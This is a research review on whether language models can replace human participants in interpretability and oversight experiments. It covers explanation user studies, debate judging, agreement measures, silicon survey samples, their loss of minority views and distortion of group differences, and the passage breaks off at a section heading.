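# Can language models stand in for human subjects in interpretability and oversight studies?

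## What human subjects contribute, and three ways a model can replace them

Interpretability research tries to explain how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Oversight research looks for ways people can check AI systems, including systems that know more than the people checking them. Both fields rely on human subjects to test whether a method works, because someone has to read the explanation or act as the overseer. Researchers increasingly give these roles to language models. A language model is a stand-in when its responses serve as evidence of what human subjects would do. What it has to reproduce depends on what human subjects contribute to the study.

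### Studies of explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", so the need for people is part of the definition. They argued that explanations matter where nobody can write down in advance everything a system should do. People can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or write a formula that captures every kind of unfairness in a loan decision, so someone has to look at the system's reasons and decide whether they hold up. An explanation should help that person predict the system, correct it, or trust it only where trust is warranted.

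Researchers can test this with real users on the real task (for example, doctors making diagnoses) or with lay people on a simplified one. They can also skip people and score explanations by a formal proxy, such as how few features an explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate once human experiments had validated them. In practice, researchers often use only a proxy. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, cites an estimate that only about 20% of evaluations of explanations involve human subjects.

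Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a typical study of this kind. They measured simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets its reader predict what the explained system will do. Their 32 participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The systems were two classifiers: one labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other guessed from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. A session went as follows:

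1. The participant studied 16 examples, each with its correct label and the classifier's prediction, but no explanation.
2. The participant predicted the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The participant returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicted the classifier's output on the new inputs again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the effect of the explanations. Hase and Bansal balanced the test items between those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, so that working out the true label would not help participants predict its output. In a second version of the test, participants saw an input, the classifier's output and an explanation, and then predicted the output for an edited copy of the input. Few of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME, which lists the features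 that most influenced a decision, raised accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points.

Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped them. Rong and colleagues report a similar pattern across the literature, where how well people feel they understand a system often differs from how well they do understand it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%.

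A rating, then, measures plausibility rather than simulatability. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects what actually produced the system's output. They argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the system would not need one. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending.

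Better user performance does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A model that replaces human raters has the same limit, because even a perfect match to their ratings reproduces only their judgments of plausibility.

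### Oversight experiments

In oversight research, the human is part of the method. One proposal, debate, has two AI systems argue opposite answers to a question while a human judge picks the winner. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), debate with a strong judge should bring out correct answers that the judge could not have found alone, but with a weak judge it may reward whichever side exploits the judge's biases. Nobody can tell from theory whether people are strong enough judges, so researchers have to test them on questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges do not.

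Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people for such an experiment, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19. In each session, the participant judged one factual claim about the disease true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then went through three rounds of argument. In debate sessions, two AI systems took opposite sides and the participant could question either. In consultancy sessions, a single system argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. The participant then gave a final verdict, a new confidence rating and a written justification. The researchers scored the verdicts against labels that experts had documented from scientific papers, and accuracy was ten percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Comparing participants' first and final verdicts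 also shows how often people abandon a correct answer under pressure from a persuasive system, a weakness that matters to anyone employing human overseers.

### Why researchers look for substitutes

Human studies take time. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 candidates to find 68 participants, whose 896 usable sessions took about 11 minutes each, or about 160 hours in total. Experts are even harder to find. In the survey by Rong and colleagues, one medical study had fourteen professionals and another had five radiologists. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) suggests letting models vet explanations first, so that clinicians see only designs worth their time. Models answer quickly and cheaply, and another team can rerun the same prompts as long as the provider keeps the same model available, whereas repeating a human study requires recruiting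 new participants.

Replacing human subjects with a model does not always save much money. In a small evaluation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 lay participants assessed a pool of 120 explanations. Each earned £3 for about 20 minutes of work, so payments totalled £36.

### Respondent, simulator, judge

"Replacing participants with a model" covers three different substitutions, and each needs its own comparison.

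A model can play a respondent. The researcher gives it a persona, which is a description of a person (age, politics, beliefs), and tells it to answer as that person would. A set of survey answers produced this way is called a silicon sample. Most such questions have no correct answer, so researchers can only compare the sample with real people who fit the description, looking at how answers spread, how groups differ, and how answers shift when the experimenter changes something. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which concerns simulated participants in experiment design, cites work by Liu and colleagues in which different models given the same personas produced significantly different response patterns. Only one of those models reproduced the simple expectation that the framing of a question sways economists less than lay people.

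A model can also act as a simulator, taking the participant's place in a study like Hase and Bansal's. It reads the explanation and predicts what the explained system will do. Researchers can compare its predictions with the system's real outputs or with the predictions of human readers. The comparison with real outputs requires no human data, but a simulator can score well on it without relying on the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that simulators could score well by solving the classification task themselves, and that adding explanations changed their predictions only a little. A human reader who knew less about the task might have needed the explanation.

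Finally, a model can act as a judge that rates or ranks explanations, or decides who won a debate. The experimenter can compare its verdicts with the truth, if known, or with the verdicts of human judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) used a model as its only judge and lists this among its limitations, because a model probably does not replicate human judgment well on subjective questions, where the verdict depends heavily on the judge's prior beliefs.

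### Doing the task well, and doing it as people do

When a model serves as a simulator or judge, it is easy to confuse the aim of getting correct verdicts, as a team building an automated overseer would want, with that of getting the verdicts people would give, errors included, to learn how human overseers would fare. Developers build models for the first aim. In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) points out that they engineer models to surpass average human performance and tune them for accuracy and helpfulness, so it is a mistake to assume that the models resemble an average human.

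An invented example shows how far the aims can diverge. People and a model answer 100 yes/no items with known answers. The people's majority vote is right on 70 items, and the model is right on 90. If the model's 10 errors all fall among the 30 items that the people got wrong, the two agree on 80 items, 70 that both got right and 10 that both got wrong. If the model's errors all fall on items that the people got right, the two agree only on the 60 items that both got right. Agreement must therefore lie between 60% and 80%.

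A less accurate model, right on 70 items, could agree with the people on all 100 or on as few as 40. A perfect model would agree with them on exactly 70. Once a model is more accurate than the people, every further item it gets right lowers the highest agreement it can reach, so a better judge can be a worse stand-in. The lost agreement is on the items that mislead people, and an oversight experiment is largely a search for those items. There are 30 of them in the example, and the 90% model can reproduce the people's errors on at most 10.

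Matching accuracy doesn't guarantee that models judge as humans do, either. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, model judges without personas were right 69.8% of the time and human judges 70.1%. With those accuracies on a shared set of yes/no items, the two groups could agree on anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100% of the answers. Model judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time, which the paper presents as a promising sign for supervising advanced AI systems. It may well be one, but the extra accuracy is not evidence that the personas judged as their human counterparts did.

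### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It flatters raters who both say yes most of the time, because they will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater answers yes. If the people and the model each answer yes on 85% of items, they would agree by chance on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In each row of this invented table, the people and the model agree on 80 of 100 items.

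| How often each says yes | Both yes | Only people yes | Only model yes | Both no | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 85% | 75 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 74.5% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 82% | −0.11 |

In the bottom row the people and the model never once say no to the same item, and percentage agreement hides it completely.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, computed kappa on whether each answer was right or wrong, instead of on the answers. Chance agreement then depends on the two accuracies. For the 70% people and the 90% model it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, so kappa can only range from −0.18 to 0.41. The same 80 agreements would give an ordinary kappa of 0.60 if both sides said yes half the time. Readers therefore can't compare kappas from different papers without knowing which version each paper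 used.

Geirhos and colleagues used the measure on image recognition. Neural networks agreed with one another about which pictures they got wrong more consistently than people did, while the consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the experiments. These were vision networks from 2020, but with language models too, agreement among several models seems to be weak evidence that people would agree with them. The natural comparison for a model's kappa with one person is the kappa between two people.

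Often a researcher only needs to know which explanation people would find most useful, and item-by-item agreement is unnecessary. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues distinguish absolute alignment (the model gives an explanation the same rating as people do) from general alignment (the model's ratings lead to the same conclusion about which explanation is better). The usual measure of general alignment is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the numbers behind them. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, 0 when they show no overall tendency to agree or disagree, and −1 when one reverses the other.

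A model can rank conditions in the same order as people do even when every average it gives is wrong. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) compares this to two badly calibrated thermometers that still agree on which of two rooms is warmer. The calibration error for a condition is the model's mean response minus the human mean. Two conditions keep their order whenever their calibration errors differ by less than their human means do. Suppose people rate three explanations 3.0, 3.4 and 4.0 on average, and a model rates them 4.1, 4.3 and 4.6. The calibration errors of 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6 are all large, but for each pair of explanations they differ by less than the human means do, so the rank correlation is 1.

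The model still halves the gap between the worst explanation and the best, from 1.0 to 0.5, and rank correlation does not reflect that. Small gaps are also easily reversed. If people had separated two explanations by only 0.1, a difference of 0.2 between the calibration errors, in the wrong direction, would have reversed their order. With three conditions, a common number in user studies, rank correlation can take only four values when there are no ties (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), and a model that ordered the conditions at random would get a perfect score one time in six.

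## Survey answers: where the distributions match and where minority views are lost

Opinion surveys are the best-tested use of models as stand-ins for respondents, because public datasets record how thousands of real people answered. The three datasets that come up repeatedly are the American National Election Studies (ANES) on voting and politics, the General Social Survey (GSS) on American social attitudes, and the World Values Survey (WVS) on religion, morality and politics in many countries.

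### How a silicon sample is made

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For each real survey participant, they wrote a short first-person backstory from the person's recorded attributes (for example conservative, strong Republican, white, male, upper-class, young). They then had the model continue the text from where the answer would come.

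The backstories also correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the population. If V is a vote and B a background, the share of each vote in a population is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The mix of backgrounds in GPT-3's training text does not match the electorate's. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the distribution of backgrounds, P(B), from real ANES participants and used the model only for the distribution of answers given a background, P(V | B). The accuracy of the result depends on how well the model reproduces the answers of people with a given background, a property they call algorithmic fidelity.

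In the first study in "Out of One, Many", GPT-3 and real respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged the lists without knowing who had written them. The judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Individual lists from the model therefore look plausible, but a collection of them can still contain the wrong mix of views.

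A later study in the same paper was more demanding. The model received a respondent's real values on all but one of the chosen ANES variables and generated the missing answer, as *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) explains in its own rerun of the procedure. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), which is otherwise critical of using models as respondents, describes GPT-3 as fairly well calibrated on this task. But the model saw up to eleven facts about each person, so much of the pattern in the finished sample came from the people themselves. A researcher who wants to skip the human survey would not have those answers.

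### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave the model far more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, covering their life stories and views on current issues. The researchers put each person's whole transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The participants answered 177 GSS questions, then answered them again two weeks later.

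The agents matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, while the participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, the source of the widely quoted claim that the agents match people's answers 85% as accurately as people do themselves. This doesn't mean that 85% of the agents' answers were right, since they missed nearly a third. Random guessing would have matched 27%. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, or about 58% before the division.

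Dividing by the person's own consistency makes sense because nobody can reliably predict an answer that changes from one occasion to the next. But the normalised score can exceed 1.0 when a model always gives the person's most common answer. Suppose someone says yes to a question on 80% of occasions. Two of their own answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a model that always answers yes will match them 80% of the time, for a normalised score of 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18.

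### Four ways to compare a generated sample with a real one

Researchers use four kinds of test, and the later ones catch failures that the earlier ones miss:

1. Individual accuracy is the share of questions on which a generated respondent gives the same answer as the real person it represents.
2. Marginal distributions show whether the right share of the sample gives each answer, one question at a time.
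3. Correlations between questions show whether people who give one answer also tend to give another.
4. Coverage of whole respondents shows whether each real person has a generated counterpart with a similar full set of answers.

Perfect individual accuracy would guarantee success on the other three. Real scores are far from perfect, and a respectable score guarantees very little.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared two Claude and two Llama models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On ten GSS questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time; the best model tied with it, and the worst was right 49.6% of the time. On WVS questions from 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models were right 17.0% to 24.9% of the time when asked for a single answer.

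The same models did much better on marginal distributions, especially when prompted to give a probability for each option. Chen and colleagues measured the gap between model and human distributions with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On the GSS, it was 0.011 to 0.023 when models gave probabilities and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. So a model can give a fairly good estimate of how Americans split on a familiar question, even though it predicts individual Americans' answers no better than a lookup table.

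A generated sample can match the real distribution of answers to every question without containing realistic people. In an invented example, 100 real readers of an AI explanation are asked whether it was clear and whether they would rely on the system. Fifty answer yes to both questions and 50 answer no to both. In a generated sample of the same size, 50 readers find the explanation clear but would not rely on the system, and 50 find it unclear but would rely on the system. Both samples have 50% yes answers to each question, but no generated reader gives the same pair of answers as any real reader.

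Comparing correlations would reveal this failure, because every real reader gives the same answer to both questions and every generated reader gives different answers. With three questions, even the correlations can match. Suppose every real reader says yes to none or exactly two of the questions, and every generated reader says yes to exactly one or all three, with the four possible patterns in each sample equally common. In both samples, each question still gets 50% yes and no two questions are correlated, but no generated reader gives the same set of answers as any real reader.

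### The respondent coverage gap

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, built a measure for this fourth kind of test. They treat each respondent as a list of answers to 100 questions. The distance between two respondents is their average disagreement per question, from 0 for identical answers to 1 for the largest possible difference. The respondent coverage gap (RCG) is

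RCG = d₉₅(human → generated) / d₉₅(human → other human).

Kumagae and Kaneko measure how well a generated sample covers a population with a ratio of two distances. The numerator is the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest generated respondent. The denominator is the same percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means that the generated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would. When they replaced the generated sample with a second human sample, the score was 1.001 on the WVS and 1.000 on the ANES.

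They also computed the off-support ratio, which reverses the comparison by using the distance from each generated respondent to the nearest real one. A value well above 1 means the model produces people unlike anyone in the survey. A value below 1, together with a high RCG, means the generated respondents cluster around typical real ones and leave unusual ones without a close match.

Kumagae and Kaneko used data from 2,594 American respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS) and 5,453 respondents to the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES). They formed groups that shared up to eight attributes, such as women in their thirties, and kept those with at least 100 real members. Six models each simulated 100 respondents per group, answering one question at a time with up to three of the respondent's earlier answers in the prompt.

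Three statistical generators serve as baselines. The first draws each answer independently from the human distribution for that question. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between answers to pairs of questions. The third, a latent class model, assumes two types of respondent, each with its own answer distributions. The calibrated columns show the RCG after Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human distribution on every question.

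| Generator | RCG, WVS | RCG, ANES | Calibrated RCG, WVS | Calibrated RCG, ANES | Off-support ratio, WVS | Off-support ratio, ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 | – | – | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 | – | – | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 | – | – | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
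| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Every model covered the real respondents less well than independent draws did, even though independent draws ignore any connection between answers. This comparison favours the statistical generators because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and scored them on the same human data. In a fairer check, they fitted the generators to 100 people in a group and scored them on 100 others. On the WVS, independent draws scored 1.165, the copula 1.088, and the models 1.186 to 1.264. On the ANES, Llama 3.3 70B tied with independent draws and the other models still did worse.

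Even in that check, the statistical generators learned from the group's human answers, which a researcher replacing a survey would not have. The scores therefore show how much the models could improve, but they don't justify using a copula instead. Calibration brought all six models' scores below that of independent draws but not below the copula's. This suggests that the models capture some of the links between answers, though less well than the copula's simple description of pairwise links.

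Generating more respondents helps, but slowly. With 10,000 generated respondents for every 100 real ones, the value for independent draws fell to 1.003, while the values for the three open-weight models tested at that size were still between 1.09 and 1.13.

A common correlation measure did not detect the problem. On the WVS, independent draws scored 0.994, while one half of the human data scored 0.995 against the other half. The measure tracks how group averages move together across groups, so shuffling answers among people within a group doesn't change it. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* reached a similar conclusion with a different test, in which a classifier could tell model-generated census records from real ones with very high accuracy.

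### Variance collapse

The clearest difference between generated and real samples is that generated answers vary too little. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to imitate 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the WVS, each described by 14 demographic attributes. They generated 30 copies of each person and compared the answers on 27 questions about immigration and ethics.

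The generated averages were moderately close to the human ones, off by about 0.4 human standard deviations, but the generated answers varied much less. Their standard deviation was 24% of the human figure when the model received the questionnaire in pieces and 23% when it received everything at once. On eight questions, all 60,360 generated respondents gave the same answer. Real Singaporeans averaged 2.51 on a ten-point scale for whether benefit fraud can be justified, while every generated Singaporean chose 1, "never justifiable". Answers about homosexuality varied the most relative to human answers, with 70% of the human standard deviation when the questionnaire came in pieces and 66% when it came all at once.

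The same thing happens inside narrow groups. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, put two ANES questions, on abortion and unauthorised immigrants, to GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models. They wrote personas for 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion, and calculated the probability of each answer instead of collecting a few samples. On abortion, GPT-4 and the largest Llama put more than 95% of the probability on one answer in 80% of subgroups, while 40% of subgroups in the human data were that uniform. On immigration, 30% of subgroups were that uniform in the human data, compared with close to 100% for three of the four models.

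The true gap is probably larger, because people in a very small subgroup can easily all agree by chance. The 6,475 respondents were spread over 395 subgroups, so the average subgroup had about 16 people and many must have had only a few. But by this 95% threshold, the two smaller Llama models were no more uniform than people on abortion, although their answers varied less overall.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found a much milder collapse in the spread of answers in a survey on Taiwan's 2024 election. The standard deviation of three models' answers was 67% to 85% of the human figure. The prompts included each respondent's answers to 28 other questions and the share of the population that gave each answer. The figure was 72% for a random forest, a standard statistical predictor, trained on about 960 people from the same survey, and 38% for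 a logistic regression that used only demographics.

A little statistics explains why ordinary predictors lose variety too. The variance of people's answers splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages.

A predictor that gives everyone their group's average keeps only the variance between groups. If demographics explain 6% of the variance, its predictions will have √0.06, or about 24%, of the human standard deviation, which is close to the Singapore figure. This does not prove that GPT-5.4 was producing group averages, but it shows that the spread can shrink this much without a defect specific to language models. The shrinkage is still a failure for a silicon sample, which should reflect the differences between individuals.

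### Caricature and flattening of groups

Researchers call the loss of variety within a group flattening, and the exaggeration of what supposedly sets the group apart caricature. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly group membership determines answers:

η² = variance between group averages / total variance.

The share of variation in answers explained by group membership is 0 when all groups have the same average and 1 when groups differ and everyone within a group gives the same answer. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. For views on whether men should work while women look after the home, the share was about 10% among real Americans and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

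Flattening (losing minority views within a group) and caricature (exaggerating differences between groups) can have the same cause. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of an equally large second group would answer yes. Group membership then explains 4% of the variance in answers (η² = 0.04). If a model gives everyone their group's majority answer, 0% of the first group and 100% of the second answer yes. This removes the minority within each group, widens the gap between the groups from 20 to 100 percentage points, and raises η² to 1.

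This kind of exaggeration can lead researchers to study the wrong people. When Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the demographic group most likely to hold an attitude, the result differed from the human data in 50% of GSS comparisons and 72% of WVS comparisons. An oversight researcher using a model to find the users most likely to trust an AI system too much could make the same mistake.

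Models often get the direction of a difference between groups right. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 did so in 82.9% of cases, Opus 5.5 in 80.9%, and a demographic statistical model in 76.8%. A prediction of no difference counted as half right, so 50% is the score expected with no knowledge of the groups. The direction is useful, but a researcher who knows that one group is more trusting than another still doesn't know how many people in either group are trusting.

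### What causes the loss

One possible cause is post-training, the further training companies use to make a model helpful and stop it from answering harmful requests. Ku and colleagues tested part of this explanation by altering three open-weight models so that they no longer refused requests, then rerunning the Taiwanese survey.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refusals removed | Share of human standard deviation, original | Share of human standard deviation, refusals removed |
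|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 45.2% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 52.0% | 84% | 76% |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 45.4% | 67% | 45% |

Removing refusal behaviour increased the variety of answers in one model and reduced it in the other two, so refusal behaviour is not a general cause of variance collapse. On the most sensitive question, whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the change lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 28.2% to 18.6% and raised Gemma's from 12.0% to 18.5%. The altered models kept the rest of their post-training, so a fuller test would compare each model with its version from before any post-training.

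Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is training for accuracy. If a share p of people hold the majority view and a model gives that answer with probability q, the chance of a match is

r = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

On a question with two options, the more often a model gives the majority answer, the more often it can be expected to match individual people, so the best strategy for matching them is to give that answer every time. If 70% of people hold the majority view, this strategy matches 70% of them, while answering in the true proportions matches only 58%.

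The proof is sound, but it applies to a model rewarded for matches. Language models are first trained to predict text under a different rule, which rewards the logarithm of the probability they give to the text that comes next. A model does best under that rule by reproducing the true proportions. The argument therefore fits later training for correct or well-liked answers better than it fits this initial training. Li and colleagues did not compare models before and after the later training.

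Persona prompts are clearly part of the problem. Demographics are weak predictors of most opinions. In the Taiwanese data, the regression that used only demographics was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always giving the most common answer. Adding attributes to a persona can also change the answer in ways that make no sense for a population, because in a real survey the answers of the smaller groups add up to the answers of the larger one. With personas that specified up to three attributes, GPT-4 mostly chose the option that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When Li and colleagues added religion as a fourth attribute, the main answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger.

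Prompt changes that should not matter also affect the predictions. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on the GSS, about 10% of the predictions from two Claude models changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they repeated the same prompt.

Sparse training data is a weaker explanation for the collapse, because the models gave nearly uniform answers even about abortion and immigration, which are among the most discussed political questions in the United States. Sparse data may still explain why generated answers are less accurate for some groups than others. Lam and colleagues cite work on Singapore by Tan and colleagues in which generated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

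### Which remedies help

Interviews help the most among methods that leave the model unchanged. In a later version of their study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues compared prompts containing only demographics with prompts containing a person's interview and survey answers.

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
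| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

With only a person's demographics, the model's simulation agreed with that person on 61% of answers and with a simulation of no specific person on 75%. With interviews and surveys, it agreed more with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%), but every distortion in the table remained.

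Building simulated people this way requires interviewing real ones. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Shorter interviews might work nearly as well, since randomly deleting 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews are most worthwhile when researchers will use the same simulated people in many studies.

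Interviews did not help the simulations predict behaviour. In five economic games played for real money, no prompted simulation predicted participants' choices better than the sample average did. Researchers studying AI oversight often need to know what people do with an explanation, not only what they think of it, so the games may be a better guide than the attitude questions.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, reduced distortion in simulated attitudes more than prompting did. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model on participants' own responses together with their interviews and surveys. Across eight measures of distortion, this closed a median of 69% of the gap between the demographics-only simulation and real people, compared with 53.5% for the best prompts and 28% for fine-tuning on demographics alone. In the games, however, the fine-tuned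 models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

The specialised model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* needs no interviews or individual training records and runs on a laptop. On the kinds of opinion surveys it was trained on, about 6.1% of its answers would have had to change to match the human distribution, about the same as for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On new questions, the figure was 4.7%, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for the two Claude models. A study of a new explanation method consists of new questions, so the larger general models look like the safer choice.

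Calibration, as in the coverage experiment, fixes the marginal distributions by construction. It also requires the human distributions, which are often what the researcher wants to find out. (Combining model answers with a small human sample is a related approach with its own statistics.)

More reasoning and larger models give mixed results. Kumagae and Kaneko found that more reasoning lowered GPT-5.4-nano's coverage gap, mostly between no reasoning and a little, but also moved its generated people closer to typical profiles. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generally covered people better than smaller models in the same families. On the ANES, their coverage gaps were slightly smaller than that of independent draws, but no setting beat the copula. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

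Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, moved each model's coverage gap by at most 0.033. Including all of a generated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt, instead of up to three, narrowed the gap for every model on both surveys. This change is easy to make, but again it didn't narrow the gap to the copula's level.

### What a lost minority does to a study of explanations

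In a study of whether an explanation misleads people, the misled readers are usually a minority. Suppose 200 people read a plausible but wrong explanation. Of the 80 who are new to the subject, 30% believe it, and of the 120 with some experience, 5% do. The explanation therefore misleads 24 + 6 = 30 readers, or 15%.

A stand-in that gives each persona its group's majority answer yields a misled rate of 0%, but it matches 170 of the 200 individuals (85%). A stand-in that draws answers in the true proportions would yield the correct rate, about 15%, but match only 77.5% of individuals on average. Choosing between them by individual accuracy would therefore favor the first, which cannot detect that anyone was misled.

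The majority-answer stand-in can also overestimate how many readers are misled. If 60% of the newcomers believed the explanation, the real total would be 54 readers, or 27%. The stand-in would count all 80 newcomers as misled, which gives 40%.

A partial collapse also distorts the results. For a yes/no outcome with a share p of yes answers, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a given loss of spread corresponds to a particular error in the share. The next table applies three of the survey figures to a true share of 15%, assuming that the stand-in errs towards the majority. The numbers are only illustrative, because results from survey questions with longer scales don't translate exactly to yes/no outcomes.

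| Share of human standard deviation kept | Misled readers reported | Out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 30 |
| 87% (interviews and surveys, Park and colleagues) | 10.8% | about 22 |
| 70% (demographics only, Park and colleagues) | 6.7% | about 13 |
| 24% (Singapore, Lam and colleagues) | 0.7% | 1 or 2 |

Even the best of these samples would miss more than a quarter of the misled readers.

The majority-answer stand-in would also hide differences between explanations. If a second explanation misled only 5% of each group, the stand-in would produce no misled readers for either explanation, even though the first misleads 30 readers and the second 10. Generating more readers would only make the wrong answer look more certain. With no misled readers among 2,000 generated ones, the usual 95% upper limit on the share misled is about 0.15%, a hundredth of the true figure for the first explanation.

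## Reactions to treatments, wording and assistants

A model that reproduces a population's opinions may still react differently from that population in an experiment. The model can learn those opinions from published polls, but an experiment tests how people respond when researchers change something, for example whether adding a warning makes readers trust an AI system less.

### Sign, size and variation

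Whatever the researchers change is the treatment, and the treatment effect is the difference it makes to the average response:

treatment effect = mean response with the treatment − mean response without it.

A stand-in has a calibration error in each condition. Writing e₁ for the error with the treatment and e₀ for the error without it,

model effect = human effect + (e₁ − e₀).

Only the difference between the errors matters, so accurate averages and an accurate effect are separate achievements. Here are invented trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

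| | Without warning | With warning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 46 | −4 |
| Model A | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Model B | 70 | 66 | −4 |

Model A gets the sign of the effect wrong even though it is never more than 3 points off, while Model B is 20 points off in both conditions but gets the effect exactly right.

A stand-in can match the average effect and still miss how the effect varies across people. Suppose the warning lowers trust by 20 points among novices and raises it by 20 among experts, who take it as a mark of honesty. With equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, and a stand-in whose answers don't change with the warning would match it. Researchers look for such variation by testing for interactions, where the effect of one factor, such as the warning, depends on another, such as the reader's expertise.

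### Predicting the results of survey experiments

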